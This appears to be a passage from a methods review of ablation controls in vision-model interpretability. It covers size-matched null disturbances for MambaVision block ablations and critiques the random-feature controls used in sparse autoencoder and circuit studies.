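Researchers also remove parts of a network and treat the loss of accuracy as a measure of what the missing part contributed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, point out that accuracy may fall because the network depends on what the part computed, or because the network is so sensitive at that point that any disturbance of the same size would do similar harm.

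MambaVision is an image classifier whose later layers combine Mamba blocks and attention blocks. Mamba blocks process the patches of an image in order and update a running summary, while attention blocks compare patches directly. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, the numbers that represent every patch and pass from block to block.

Kousar and Zia used mean ablation, which replaces a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$ over 256 reference pictures. This adds a disturbance $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. Their size-matched null adds the same numbers in a different order. If the ablation changes three channels by 3, −1 and 2, the null might change them by 2, 3 and −1. Both disturbances have a length of $\sqrt{14}$, or about 3.7, and enter at the same place, but the null's has lost its relation to what the block computed. The content effect of block $b$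 is the difference in accuracy between the two, in percentage points:

$$C_b = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{null}} - a_i^{\text{real}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures, and $a_i$ is 1 if the network classifies picture $i$ correctly under that condition and 0 if it doesn't. Kousar and Zia averaged the null over ten random orders and used all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. A positive $C_b$ means the real ablation did more harm than a disturbance of equal size.

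Removing a single block from MambaVision-T, the smallest version, lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 points. The nulls lowered it by nearly as much. The content effect averaged −0.016 points over the 12 blocks, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Before the main runs, the researchers had decided to treat any effect within 0.10 points of zero as equivalent to none. A second null, which kept each number in place and randomly reversed some of the signs, gave almost the same average.

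Removing one block caused a drop of 1.13 points, the largest for any block in the network. Shuffled disturbances at the same place caused an average drop of 1.29 points, so the drop from removal is no evidence that the network depends especially on what this block computes. Without this control, someone using a standard analysis would conclude that the block is the most important in the network.

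The same test found content effects in two transformers without Mamba blocks. Removing one block of DeiT-Small did as much as 4.2 points more harm than the matching null, and the largest such difference for Swin-T was 1.0 point. These maximums aren't comparable with the figure for MambaVision-T, which is an average. The two transformers' averages are also close to zero (−0.11 and +0.07 points), because positive and negative effects cancel out. The table gives comparable figures for the networks.

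| | MambaVision-T | Swin-T | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss from removing one block, in points | 0.34 | 1.66 | 2.10 |
| Largest effect with the real ablation worse | 0.19 | 1.01 | 4.22 |
| Largest effect with the null worse | 0.16 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Content share, accuracy | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Content share, rank of the correct category | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.97 |

The content share is the typical size of the content effects divided by the typical size of the losses, after a correction for sampling noise. It is 0 if the nulls reproduce every loss and 1 if the content effects are as large as the losses. For accuracy, MambaVision-T's content share is close to Swin-T's, so Kousar and Zia don't claim that MambaVision-T's blocks lack content effects. MambaVision differs mainly in that losing any one block does little harm.

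Removing all six Mamba blocks of MambaVision-T at once caused a loss of 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Removing all six attention blocks caused a loss of 20.6 points, 7 times the sum. Across the three sizes of MambaVision, the ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. The blocks can evidently compensate for one another, as redundant cues can.

Part of this extra loss could come from disturbances that point the same way and add up. Kousar and Zia tested this by shuffling every block's disturbance within a stage in the same order, which keeps the disturbances aligned. The loss under these aligned nulls was only 1.8 points for the Mamba blocks and 7.8 for the attention blocks, so the content of a whole group clearly matters. The evidence is weaker for pairs of blocks, because aligned nulls reproduced most of the extra loss in three of the four strongest pairs.

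The experiment can't show whether attention blocks matter more than Mamba blocks in general. In each stage of MambaVision, all the Mamba blocks come before all the attention blocks, so the kind of block and its depth always vary together.

### Equal disturbance and equal damage

A size-matched null tests whether the content of a disturbance matters, and a matched comparison tests which cue a network relies on more. Neither can replace the other, because disturbances of equal size can destroy very different amounts of information. For example, the five-pixel shift changes many pixel values but destroys almost no category information, while a blur that changed the pixels by the same total amount might erase the texture.

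Removing the output of DeiT-Small's first layer lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, but the shuffled disturbance of the same size lowered it by 10.1. Kousar and Zia note that shuffling can move large values into channels that normally hold small ones, which badly disrupts some networks.

An ablation removes the block's output, while the null leaves it in the stream and adds an unrelated disturbance. Even if both reduce accuracy by the same amount, the block may have computed something useful, which the disturbance may have partly obscured.

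Researchers could build a size-matched null for image operators too. They would subtract a photograph from its blurred version, rearrange the differences and add them back to the photograph. If this lowered accuracy as much as blur did, the drop under blur would be weak evidence that the model relies on texture. The seam test of Burgert and colleagues has a similar purpose, since it adds the seams that shuffling creates without moving the tiles. A size-matched null still wouldn't show whether blur and distortion destroy equal amounts of category information.

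Matching by category damage is less useful for block ablations than for image operators. An image operator removes information from the picture before it enters the network, so researchers can measure the loss separately from the network's response. With a block ablation, the category information lost is a large part of what the block contributes. Adjusting two ablations to remove equal amounts of category information would erase much of the difference researchers wanted to measure.

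### Controls in studies of features and circuits

Many recent studies remove individual features, which are smaller than a block. These features are patterns learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of such patterns, with only a few active at a time. Researchers look at the pictures that activate a feature most, give it a name such as "landing gear", and remove it to see whether the vision model's answers change. The names also need a control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for CLIP with randomly initialized ones and found that the trained ones' features did not always look much clearer.

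Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used random regions as a control. He trained an autoencoder on a network that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft and chose eight features that seemed to correspond to parts such as cockpits and fuselage windows. Blurring the area around where a feature was most active changed the network's answer in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same picture.

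The control matches the strength of the blur but not the information it removes. A random area may contain mostly sky or runway, so blurring it would do less harm whether or not the autoencoder had found anything special. The size of the area isn't fully matched either. The network divides each picture into a seven-by-seven grid, and Sharma blurred three-by-three squares, cut off at the image border. A square around a randomly chosen cell therefore covers about 7.4 cells on average instead of 9. Blurring random areas of the aircraft would be a stricter test.

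Sharma also switched off the features inside the network. Doing this across the whole picture lowered the correct family's score by 0.098 on average, compared with 0.000 for random features, and never changed the network's answer. The random features are a weak control, because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive in any one place and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing.

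Circuit studies, which trace chains of features from the picture to the answer, face the same difficulty. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how CLIP recognizes abstract ideas in icons, such as anger in a picture of a face with fire. The circuits contained about 162 features per icon. Adding strong noise to the most important features typically divided the probability of the correct concept by 4 to 30, depending on how much of the circuit was disturbed. Adding the same noise to an equal number of random features outside the circuit reduced that probability by less than 1%.

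This control matches the number of features and the noise setting, but not the features' layers or usual activity. About 95% of the features are inactive in any one picture, so most of the random ones were probably contributing nothing. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues replaced the circuit with random features, keeping the number in each layer the same. They then restored the most active 4% of the features outside the original circuit. The correct concept's score reached 98% of its normal value with the real circuit, but less than 25% with the random one. This is a better control because it matches the number of features in each layer, but it still doesn't match their activity.

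In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and paired their most similar features. He then tested whether removing one feature in a pair changed the network's output in nearly the same way as removing the other. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the layer and the network. When he shuffled the partners for comparison, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

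The shuffled pairs were very unlikely to pass, however. Li's error measure is the squared difference between the two changes, divided by the squared size of the first, and a pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A partner with no effect has an error of 1, and a partner with an unrelated effect of equal size has an error of about 2. The control rules out chance matches but not a partner that is merely similar, such as another feature active on the same part of the object. Effect sizes don't need to be matched separately, because a partner whose effect is much too large or too small fails Li's measure.

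*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used a stricter control in language models. It compared each feature tied to a single token, which is a word or part of a word, with five random features of similar activation strength at the same positions in the text. Removing the single-token features still did more harm, even among the quarter with the weakest activation. Vision studies could easily adopt this control, since the autoencoder already provides the activation strength of every feature in every part of the picture. The control would exclude inactive features from the comparison, but two equally active features could still carry different amounts of information about the category.
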